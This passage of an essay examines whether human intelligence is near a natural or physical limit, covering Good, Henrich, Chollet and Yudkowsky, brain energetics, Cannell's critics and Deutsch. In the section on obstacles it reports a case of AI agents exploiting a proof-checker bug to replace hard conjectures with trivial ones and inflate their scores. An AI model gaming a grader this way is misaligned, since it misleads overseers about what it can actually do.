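However, *Homo sapiens* spent about 96% of its history without farming, which is unexpected if a species builds a civilisation as soon as it is intelligent enough. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, an essay posted online in 2012, attributes the delay to climate. A city needs food that can be stored through bad years, which in practice means grain, and grain needs reliable seasons. The last glacial period ran from about 110,000 to 12,000 years ago, and farming began when it ended. Peoples in the Middle East, Mexico and elsewhere took it up within a few thousand years, without contact with one another. They are unlikely to have all evolved better brains at the same time, so people were probably intelligent enough to farm long before they did. This weakens Bostrom's argument, because humans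 may have evolved some way past the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation before the climate allowed them to build one.

People probably didn't get very far towards civilisation in an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, since archaeologists have found no sign of farming from that time. The essay suggests that people still had to live near lakes and rivers, because the brain needs a certain fatty acid, which they got from fish until a gene that arose about 80,000 years ago let them make it from other foods. But *Homo sapiens* had reached what is now Israel by about 100,000 years ago, apparently without the gene. So either people became abler between the two warm periods, or something else held them back.

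Even if the earliest *Homo sapiens* were capable of farming, they lived only 300,000 years ago, about 4% of the time since the split from chimpanzees. Their brains were already about as large as ours. Bostrom's "near the minimum" is therefore a fair guess, although we can't tell how near from only one civilisation.

The minimum also doesn't show how far intelligence could rise above it, so Bostrom needed other evidence. *SRG 4*, a set of notes written in 2014 for an online group reading his book, summarises his view that genetic technology might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. The methods would be to select embryos over many generations in a laboratory or to remove the harmful mutations that everybody carries. Nobody has tried either on people. But breeders have pushed many animal traits far outside their original range, and the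 existence of exceptionally able people shows that the average human brain is not the best that human biology allows.

### A machine that designs machines

If intelligence can go beyond the human level, machines might quickly go far beyond it. The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave the best-known argument for this in 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, on the condition, quoted in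 Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, that it is docile enough to tell us how to control it.

The philosopher David Thorstad counts Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who have since defended similar arguments.

Good's argument starts with a machine already far above the human level, so it can't show that such a machine is possible. It still bears on the endpoint claim because, if it works, machines that passed the best people would be unlikely to stay just above them.

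However, a machine could design better than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. A reader commenting on *SRG 4* tested this step by replacing "machine" with "person" throughout. An ultraintelligent person would surpass everybody else at improving people, and so could produce even better people, who could do the same. Another reader replied that a wasp might far outdo all other wasps at everything wasps do and still be unable to build a simple computer. The machine version is more plausible, because engineers can copy and edit a program but nobody can yet rewrite a brain. The wasp objection applies to both versions, since being much better than one's makers may still not be enough to design something better than oneself.

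The outcome also depends on whether improvements become harder to find. Suppose each machine is 10% better than its designer on some measure. After fifty rounds, the latest machine is about 117 times as good as the first. If each gain is instead half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than the starting point. Good's reasoning is compatible with either pattern, so choosing between them requires evidence about how hard improvement becomes.

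### What people inherit from one another

Good and Bostrom both treat the individual mind, human or machine, as the main source of progress. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains, and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2015) attributes human success to what he calls the collective brain rather than to individual intelligence. People copy one another, keep what works, and pass it on, so over many generations they develop tools and techniques that none of them could have invented alone. Henrich (2016) began one slide with "It's not our intelligence" in a London lecture on "the secret of our success."

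The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills illustrate his point. In 1861 they died of hunger and malnutrition by Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. They had eaten a local fern, but probably hadn't prepared it the way the Yandruwandha did to make it safe. The explorers had brains as good as the Yandruwandha's but lacked their knowledge.

Henrich also compares people with chimpanzees. The economist Jason Collins (2016) reports in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* that a trained chimpanzee is often better than a person at remembering the order of digits flashed briefly on a screen. Chimpanzees also do well at matching pennies, a game in which each player tries to outguess the other, and settle on the best strategy faster than people do. Collins hints that he doubts chimpanzees match humans in raw brain power. His doubt seems justified,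 since these tests are narrow and people who practised the memory task long enough have done about as well as the chimpanzee.

Better evidence comes from islands. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Henrich cites studies which found that Pacific islands with more people had richer traditional technology. He thinks this is because more people have more ideas and more chances to learn from somebody skilled. Large islands may also have more materials and visitors, so the correlation doesn't prove that population was the cause, but it would be hard to explain by differences in brains.

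Henrich's theory may also explain why nobody farmed during the earlier warm period. People may have been clever enough, but they were few, lived in scattered groups, and had inherited fewer techniques to build on.

The theory casts doubt on one step in Bostrom's argument, though. Henrich thinks that culture has driven genetic evolution. As useful knowledge built up, people who were better at learning it left more children, so brains and childhoods changed to make learning easier. If so, genes kept changing in response to culture after it began, and were not simply outpaced by it. The two views can be reconciled if culture grew slowly enough for genes to respond during most of prehistory, and outpaced them only after farming began. Humans would then be somewhat above the minimum intelligence needed for any culture, but still close to the minimum needed for an industrial one.

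Culture can't be the whole explanation either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to use a spoon and to respond to many spoken phrases, but never to speak. Even a chimpanzee raised among humans can absorb very little of their culture compared with a healthy child. Human success required both the brain and inherited culture, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one of them.

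If most human success comes from accumulated culture, as Henrich argues, rockets and vaccines are weaker evidence that the individual brain is exceptional. His theory therefore doesn't support the idea that human brains are near a maximum, but it raises doubts about how much a better brain could achieve without a civilisation to support it.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, used similar ideas to argue against Good in his November 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", which he first published with "impossibility" in the title. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage the next month in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

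Chollet argued that if the brain mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" They are good counterexamples to the claim about unsolvable problems, but not to the claim about taking over the world.

Yudkowsky's main answer was that people are too alike for the comparison to reveal much about what a very different kind of mind could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. He also could not have had complex mental machinery that others lacked, because sexual reproduction mixes genes. If a new ability needs ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, which is too few for natural selection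 to favour the parts. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and even geniuses have the standard human design with small variations.

Yudkowsky added that if Chollet's reasoning worked, the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees can't build rockets would show that no human could walk on the Moon. His analogy shows why we can't infer a limit on all minds from the range of human ability. But it exaggerates what brains can do alone, because reaching the Moon also took thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and people with similar brains once had only stone tools. Chollet is still right that, among humans, a much better brain doesn't bring proportionally more power.

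Chollet also denied that intelligence can be general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus.

The theorem is true, but it covers all possible problems, and a vast number of those have no pattern. In the real world the future resembles the past, so some methods can be more general than others. Yudkowsky illustrated this with coin tosses. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does well with only one kind of biased coin. A program that uses Laplace's rule estimates the chance from the tosses so far, so it can learn the bias of any coin. A person can do that and also notice a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. An ideal reasoner that considered every pattern a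 computer could generate would do better still, although no real computer could run it in full. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the theorem gives no reason to put humans at the highest.

Chollet has since argued for a limit in another way. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He had proposed a measure of this kind in a 2019 paper. He compares improving the ratio to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since further work eventually makes hardly any difference. The ratio may well have a maximum, but we would still need to know how close people are to it. Two minds that learn equally efficiently can also differ enormously in speed and memory.

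Chollet's essay comes closest to Henrich's view when it discusses what individuals can do alone. He observed that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never have learned to read. He argued that no single human could build an AI more intelligent than themselves, since that takes a civilisation of billions working over many generations. He concluded that no AI could do it alone either.

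Yudkowsky replied that the number of minds a job requires depends on what the minds are like. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played against itself for three days and surpassed what human players had learned over centuries. Both examples show that one mind can sometimes beat the accumulated efforts of many, but neither is much like ordinary research. Kasparov's opponents chose moves by vote instead of dividing up the work as scientists do. A computer can play millions of games of Go because the rules can be programmed exactly, whereas someone who designs a new drug has to wait to see what it does to patients.

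A simpler answer accepts most of what Chollet says about civilisation. A language model learns from the writings of millions of people, so it starts with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge. Many copies of it can also run at once, divide up a task and share what they find. If ability lies mainly in groups with a large store of knowledge, machines can form such groups too, and nothing in Chollet's argument limits those groups to the human level.

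Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI research is also hard to believe. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new laboratory experiments, progress might become fifty times faster. Even if that figure is wrong, it would be surprising if the extra speed made no difference. But his guess partly supports Chollet, since it implies that researchers would lose most of the thousandfold gain waiting for other things.

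Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how fast self-improving systems grow. Chollet thought that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet advances at a roughly steady pace. He judged that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agreed about the pace of recent science, but blamed badly run institutions for it. They may be part of the reason, but the number of scientists grew many times over during the twentieth century, so steady progress also suggests that discoveries became harder to make. Despite Yudkowsky's reply, this is evidence for something like the pattern of shrinking gains.

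Chollet gave good reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion would be sudden, but none to think that machines will stop at the human level. Steady progress would still take them past it, though later.

Some of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a journal paper on Bostrom's book, reserves the word for an individual's cognitive capacity and uses "techne" for the wider ability to solve problems using technology and other aids. Human intelligence in this sense has changed little since prehistory, while human techne has grown immensely. Bostrom's growth figures measure techne, so they can't show that better brains caused the growth. But a machine could surpass humans in either intelligence or techne, so anyone who claims that humans are the final stage has to say which of the two has a limit.

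### Two ceilings for evolved minds

James Miles, who writes about evolutionary theory, thinks that evolution sets the limit on intelligence. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (*Philosophy Now*, 2024), he argues that natural intelligence has two hard ceilings.

He thinks the need to keep groups stable limits how intelligent nearly all animals can become. Clever animals are good at cheating one another, so they can live together only in small groups, where cheating is easier to control. Wildebeest, which don't have to cooperate to find grass, gather in tens of thousands. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. But advanced thought needs a large population with a division of labour, so that people can specialise and learn from earlier generations. Ants and termites form large colonies only because close kinship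 and inherited roles hold them together, and these leave little room for flexible thinking.

Humans escaped through a rare event, which Miles connects with language and a brain complex enough for shared ideas. Culture could then hold together groups of thousands or millions. But after that, he argues, behaviour no longer expressed natural selection, so there was no pressure to become more intelligent. Humans therefore stopped at a higher ceiling, and any other species that escaped would stop there too. He concludes that we must be the smartest beings the universe can produce "naturally", and that intelligent aliens will have an average IQ of about 100.

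Miles presents this as an old puzzle that Darwin called "the highest & most interesting problem for the naturalist" in a December 1857 letter to Wallace. But Darwin meant the origin of humans in general, not a paradox about their intelligence. Wallace had asked whether Darwin's book would discuss humans, and Darwin was explaining why he would probably avoid the subject.

Miles also relies on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who listed eight major transitions in evolution, ending with the origin of language. Miles takes language to be the final transition. But in an interview recorded in April 1997 and published by Web of Stories, Maynard Smith said that language was only the last transition he had discussed and "not the last one that's going to happen". He thought people were already living through another, in which information passes electronically between people and between generations.

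The weakest step is the claim that culture ended natural selection. Selection continues whenever inherited differences affect how many children people raise, and culture often changes which differences matter. After some peoples began to keep cattle, for example, a gene for digesting milk in adulthood spread among them. Henrich holds that culture still drives genetic evolution. Selection may no longer favour intelligence, but that would depend on who has more children in a given society, and it could change. Even if intelligence stopped increasing because selection no longer favoured it, greater intelligence could still be possible.

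Even if selection did stop, the figure for aliens doesn't follow. Test designers define an IQ of 100 as the average score of a human population, so it is not a natural constant. Other species might cross the threshold with quite different minds. Sea creatures without hands or fire, for example, might need much more intelligence than humans did before they could build anything.

Miles and Bostrom both think that intelligence rose until a species could start a civilisation, and that evolution then had little chance to raise it further. They draw different conclusions from this, though both could be true. Bostrom infers that humans have close to the minimum intelligence that a civilisation needs, and Miles infers that they have the most that evolution will produce.

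Even then, Miles's ceiling would not apply to artificial minds. It depends on a lack of pressure to become more intelligent, and AI developers supply that pressure when they keep the systems that perform better and discard the rest. Miles doesn't claim that AI must stop at the human level. He worries that a process resembling natural selection would probably produce machines without compassion. But he also writes that intellects much higher than ours "cannot exist in this universe", which drops the word "naturally". His argument can't support that claim, because aliens who had stopped evolving greater intelligence could still build machines or alter their own brains.

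## Physical limits on brains and computers

Miles's ceiling depends on what natural selection favours, but physics might set a firmer one. If the brain were already close to the best that any physical system could do, neither breeding nor engineering could produce a much better mind, and the practical form of the endpoint claim would be true. Physical limits do constrain the brain, but it is hard to tell which of them apply to every thinking system rather than only to those made of neurons.

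### Why bigger brains bring smaller gains

Enlarging a brain seems the simplest way to improve it. The usual objection is that a baby's head has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. But human brains do most of their growing after birth, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean. In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman (2014) doubts that birth limits brain size.

Feeding a large brain was harder for our ancestors than it is for us. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest. That is roughly 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day, though Hofman puts it at 15 watts. In *The Physical Limits to Genius* (Scientific American, 2015), the science writer Douglas Fox reports the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's view that other great apes, which may forage for eight hours a day, could never feed a brain like ours.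 She thinks humans managed it only because cooking gets more calories out of food. Today a person could feed a brain twice as large with an extra sandwich or two a day. Hofman cites calculations that heat and energy supply alone would not stop the brain from growing until it was at least ten times its present size.

Hofman thinks the real obstacle is wiring. If every unit in a network has its own line to every other unit, U units need U × (U − 1) lines, counting each direction separately. Ten units need 90 lines and a hundred need 9,900. Brains need far fewer because most neurons connect only to near neighbours, but as brains get larger, their wiring still grows faster than the parts that process information. White matter, which consists of long nerve fibres, takes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. He calculates that it would fill half of a primate brain of 3,000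 cubic centimetres, a little over twice the size of ours.

Hofman estimates that processing power would peak at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres. Beyond that, the brain's folded outer layer would keep growing but take space from the deeper parts, and the brain would coordinate less well. He concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. His figures suggest more room than that, because a brain at the peak would be about two and a half times as large as ours. He also extrapolated the peak from living primates, none of which has a larger brain than humans, on the assumption that a bigger brain would keep the same design.

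A larger brain is slower too. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and most are much slower. Signals take more than a hundred times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker fibres are faster, but their energy use rises more than their speed. In *The Limits of Intelligence* (*Scientific American*, 2011), an earlier version of his article, Fox reports that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Thicker fibres also take up space, which pushes the regions they connect further apart.

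Smaller neurons would shorten the distances signals travel, and primates already benefit from this. Humans fit 86 billion neurons into a 1.4-kilogram brain, whereas a rodent with that many would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. But noise prevents neurons from shrinking much further. A neuron sends a signal when tiny gates in its membrane, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. Heat sometimes opens a gate at random. In a thick fibre, this has little effect because there are many other gates. A fibre 150 to 200 nanometres wide has so few gates that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, whose team did this calculation, thinks the brain's thinnest fibres are close to that point. They probably produce about six false signals a second already, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Stiffer gates would open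 by accident less often, but neurons would need more energy to open them.

So almost any change that helps in one way does harm in another. But Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns from further investment in the brain.

Fox gives another reason to think that evolution has little left to find. The brains of bees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but according to the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, their circuits for tasks such as vision, smell and navigation share the same basic arrangement. That arrangement may be the best possible, or only the best for circuits made of neurons, which all these animals use. Evolution has to modify what already exists, as Fox points out, but engineers who reach the limits of one material can try another.

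### The minimum energy for a computation

One physical limit applies to any computer that erases information, whatever it is made of. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, must release a certain amount of heat. Erasure reduces the number of states that the memory could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires disorder to increase somewhere else to make up for it. The minimum is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this gives:

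1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit

To compare the brain with this minimum, we need to know how much it does with its energy. Neurons pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ of these synaptic events happen each second. If all 20 watts went on them, each event would use:

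20 ÷ 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules (high estimate of activity)

20 ÷ 10¹³ = 2 × 10⁻¹² joules (low estimate of activity)

That is between about 7 million and 700 million times Landauer's minimum. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the brain, because a synaptic event probably does more than erase one bit, and some of the 20 watts keeps the cells alive. Still, the gap seems to leave enormous room for improvement.

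### Cannell's case for the brain, and the replies

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that most of this room for improvement is illusory. He wanted to know how fast AI could improve after it matched the brain. There would be plenty of room for something like Good's intelligence explosion if hardware could become a million times more efficient than the brain, but much less if the brain is already near the practical limit.

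Cannell first argues that reliable switching requires much more energy than Landauer's minimum of about 0.02 electronvolts. A switch that uses only that much energy gives the wrong result almost half the time. Cutting the error rate to 1% requires about 0.1 electronvolts, and near-perfect reliability requires about 1 electronvolt, or fifty times the minimum.

Sending bits along wires also takes energy. Cannell pictures a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that passing a bit through each tile takes this minimum energy. Signalling through all the brain's wiring would then take between 0.1 and 1 watt. He thinks the real figure is within about ten times that.

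Cannell also thinks a synapse does something like multiply two numbers, and that the more precise synapses are accurate to about 8 bits. A synapse works in analogue form, by letting through more or less charge, so random variation in the number of charged particles makes the result less precise. Getting 8 bits of accuracy takes about 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules in total. The brain uses only about 12 times that much energy per operation on the high estimate of synaptic activity, which he favours, and about 1,250 times on the low estimate.

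Cannell's account also explains why brains are slow. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while computer chips go through about a billion steps in the same time. He puts the brain's power at 10 watts, so a brain that ran a million times faster would need 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the Sun. He concludes that a slow brain with a huge memory makes the best use of so little power.

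A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects that Cannell treats engineering difficulties as laws of physics. A computer may need 1 electronvolt to hold a bit reliably, but when it erases the bit, it can in principle recover all of that energy except Landauer's minimum. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than a third of an electronvolt, so Cannell's figure of 10,000 electronvolts comes from working in analogue. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

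*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a small contest in which other critics attacked the account of wires. One entry considered a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. For each watt of signal put in, the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat, but it can in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), compared with Cannell's lower bound of about 10. A limit that follows from physics should hold for thick wires too, even though nobody could wire a brain with such a thick cable.

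The physicist Steven Byrnes explained that the tile model is wrong because the voltage on a short wire rises along the whole length at practically the same moment. No tile copies a bit from its neighbour, so no energy is spent on copying. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and judged the tile model probably invalid.

Cannell answered the thermodynamic objections by saying that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and that almost nobody is working on the alternative. He agreed that he should state this restriction more consistently. The restriction makes his claim more plausible, and the claim may still matter for how much the next few generations of chips can improve. But a claim about machines that engineers already know how to build can't show that the brain is near the limit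 for all possible machines.

### Watts and ability

Even if the brain were the most efficient computer possible, a machine could outdo it by using more power. The brain evolved to fit inside a skull and run on what one animal can eat, whereas a data centre can fill several buildings and have its own power station.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ a second, or 400 times as many. It drew roughly 30 megawatts, so by his estimate it used about 75,000 watts for each brain's worth of arithmetic, nearly 4,000 times what a brain uses.

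The estimate could be far off. Carlsmith gives a probability below 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second, but if it did, Fugaku would have been much too slow. He also warns that the right software may be very hard to create, and that a computer needs enough memory and fast enough access to it.

Memory affects how the extra power can be used. Cannell estimates that storing a network as large as the brain would have taken about a thousand graphics chips from 2021. Those chips could have run a thousand copies of it at roughly human speed, but not one copy a thousand times faster. With megawatts of power, it might therefore be easier to run many human-level minds than a single superhuman one.

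### What digital minds gain from more computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. Three concern speed and memory, where brains are most obviously limited. A language model can process several books within seconds, while a person needs several hours to read one. A program can run faster on a faster chip, or follow many lines of thought in parallel. It can also hold far more in working memory than a person, who may forget a phone number before writing it down.

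The remaining advantages arise because a program is separate from the machine that runs it. It can move to a better computer when its old one wears out. Developers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Copies can also share what they learn without having to put it into words. A surgeon takes well over a decade to train, and most of her skill dies with her. If a machine had the same skill, a hospital could have a hundred copies within hours, and a lesson that one copy learned from a difficult operation could reach all the others the same day.

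Brains may keep some advantages over computers, such as analogue computation, which could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's suggestion that people form deep abstractions because they can exchange so little information. People can say only a few words a second, so they must learn to work out what matters, a skill that a machine able to take in and send out everything might never need. Training on human writing seems to give machines many human abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

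They also set out six limits that would bind even a superintelligence. Physics limits how fast signals travel and how much information fits into a given space. Some experiments have to run in real time, so finding out whether a drug prevents a disease for ten years takes ten years, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace the trial. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible. Nobody can observe the world completely or measure it exactly, which limits prediction and control. Some problems would take more steps than any computer could carry out. Others are logically impossible to solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop.

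There is no evident reason for any of these limits to lie near human ability. Light, for example, travels about 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signal. We can also infer little from the limits about particular tasks, because an approximate answer is often easy to find when a perfect one is too hard to find. Finding the shortest route through thousands of towns can take impractically long, but planning software quickly finds routes that are only slightly longer.

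Genewein and colleagues judge a plateau at the human level unlikely because the advantages grow with computing power, the known limits aren't at the human level, and computing power is still growing fast. They estimate that each year better chips multiply effective computing power by 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. Together these multiply it by about 11, which they round down to 10. If AI systems stopped improving individually once they matched a typical person, but computing power kept growing at this rate, developers could run a thousand times as many of them three years later.

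The inference is stronger for groups of AI systems than for a single system, and Genewein and colleagues state it more confidently for groups. But a large group of copies may add less than its size suggests. A thousand copies of the same doctor wouldn't give a thousand independent opinions, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how much such groups gain by working together, or on which tasks. Speed could still be a large advantage. A worker who could do a year's work in a day would outperform every colleague at most jobs, even if her ideas were no better than theirs, and that would be enough to rank her above them under the practical form of the endpoint claim.

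### What could still stop progress

Computing power might stop growing, or more of it might stop producing better AI. Genewein and colleagues describe seven obstacles that could slow progress or halt it for years, but they leave open how serious each one is.

Some obstacles to AI progress have no special connection with human ability. Developers may run short of money, energy or chips, unless AI earns enough to pay for its own growth or becomes more efficient. Large neural networks may prove unable to reach the breadth of human intelligence, in which case researchers would need a different method. Research also gets harder as a field uses up its easy ideas. Keeping chips improving at their usual pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that, with effective computing power growing tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many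 artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year. This helps only once AI can do the research, and the artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Any of these could stop AI below the human level or far above it, so a halt exactly there would be a coincidence. But legislators can choose the level at which to slow AI down deliberately. The bill by Sanders and Casar covers even AI that merely matches people. Accidents or a public backlash could make such laws more likely, although rivalry between countries discourages governments from passing them.

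Three obstacles arise from AI's dependence on people, so they are better reasons to expect trouble near the human level. One is a shortage of data. Developers may run out of good human-written text later this decade, and systems trained carelessly on their own output can get worse. However, systems can also learn from simulations, trial and error, and answers they have improved with extra computing time.

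Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects that an "abstraction barrier" keeps systems trained on human concepts from forming fundamentally new ones, though they can recombine those they have. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. This is a harsh test, because that leap took many people more than two centuries, with experiments along the way. If the barrier is real, it might hold individual systems near the human level, but large groups of them could still go further because of their speed and numbers.

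Evaluation may be the hardest of the three to overcome. Training requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones, and people struggle to grade work they can't understand. Automatic graders have faults that AI systems can exploit. In a case that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others exploited it too. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the group was getting better at mathematics.

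The problem is much smaller when a result is easy to check without understanding how anyone reached it. A chess program can detect a win without a human expert, and a sound proof checker can verify a proof that no person could have found.

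## The claim that human minds can already understand anything

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is sound even if nobody understands why it works. People might eventually understand such a proof with enough study, or it might remain beyond them however long they tried. The impossibility form of the endpoint claim rules out proofs that people could never understand.

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, made the best-known case for this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He also argued, in an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, that artificial general intelligence must be possible, because computers can in principle imitate anything a physical object does, and a brain is a physical object. He thinks such machines would be people, able to understand the same things as everybody else.

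### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch starts from computational universality, the ability to carry out any computation with enough time and memory. In 1936 Turing described a simple machine that, given the right program, could run any computation that another computing machine could. It needs only a few basic operations, such as reading a symbol, replacing it and moving to the next one. For the same reason, a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, though it might take centuries to finish.

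Human brains are universal in this sense too, since a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program by hand. Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is computation, and that human brains can therefore think anything an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory. Technology can remove those limits.

A computer also needs a program. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that half of his case is about hardware and half is about software. The software half concerns explanations, which are accounts of why things are as they are. People create them by guessing and criticising their guesses. Deutsch thinks that other animals cannot do this, and that humans gained the ability in a single jump. A mind that has made the jump is a universal explainer, able to understand anything that has an explanation. No mind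 could understand more than that, so humans and any future AI that is also a universal explainer could understand the same things.

Deutsch used this argument against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes the reply from Deutsch's book. Deutsch wrote that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no tool could help, he argued, part of the world would have no explanation, and believing in such a realm would be no better than believing in the Greek gods.

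Deutsch has to explain why people with universal minds made so little progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks creativity evolved because it helped people copy one another's skills. For example, a child learning to make fire from an adult has to guess what each movement is for. But in his view, societies that depended on faithful copying punished anyone who tried something new, so nearly all of this creativity went into keeping things the same. That is possible, but there is little direct evidence of how people treated inventive children 100,000 years ago. An unstable climate or the small, scattered populations that Henrich emphasises could also explain the delay.

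### From computing to explaining

Some steps in Deutsch's argument have much better support than others. Turing proved that his universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine. He argued only informally that such machines can carry out anything we would call a computation, but nobody has found a counterexample in ninety years. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a physical version of this idea, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Quanta Magazine (2015) points out that this version might be provable from the laws of physics, although physicists don't yet have a complete set of laws. If Deutsch's version is true, a computer could simulate a brain, which supports the claim that machines can equal people.

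But universality of explanation doesn't follow from universality of computation. A laptop running payroll is a universal computer, but it can't explain anything. Whether a mind can understand everything depends on its program, so Deutsch has to show that the human program has no blind spots. In the book, he calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he only tentatively assumes that there are no other levels of universality between the two.

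Patel asked Deutsch what could prove him wrong. Deutsch said that no experiment could, because the claim that all interesting problems are soluble is a philosophical theory. He believes it because he thinks every opposing claim is a bad explanation. He argued that anyone can say any problem may be too hard for humans, so we learn nothing when someone says it about a particular one. He wants a positive reason to think a problem is insoluble, such as the proofs that certain mathematical questions are undecidable.

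It is reasonable to demand this of someone who says that people will never solve a particular problem, but less reasonable to demand it of someone who merely doubts that they can solve every problem. A locksmith who has opened every lock so far has good reason to try the next one, but she can't conclude that she could open every possible lock.

Deutsch's own view of chimpanzees raises a further difficulty. He told the writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge it would need to become a creative person, if surgeons could somehow put it there. If so, chimpanzees have more or less adequate hardware, yet they understand no physics. Adequate hardware therefore doesn't guarantee understanding, and some program might be as far above the human one as ours is above a chimpanzee's. Deutsch could reply that people would be able to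 install the better program, but this wouldn't show that humans as they are now can understand everything, since by his account a chimpanzee could receive a better program too.

His comparison with the Greek gods also leaves out the possibility that a fact people can't understand might have an ordinary natural explanation that some other mind can understand. Quantum theory was just as true and natural when apes were the most intelligent animals on Earth, even though they couldn't understand it.

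### Thirty-two million years with a pencil

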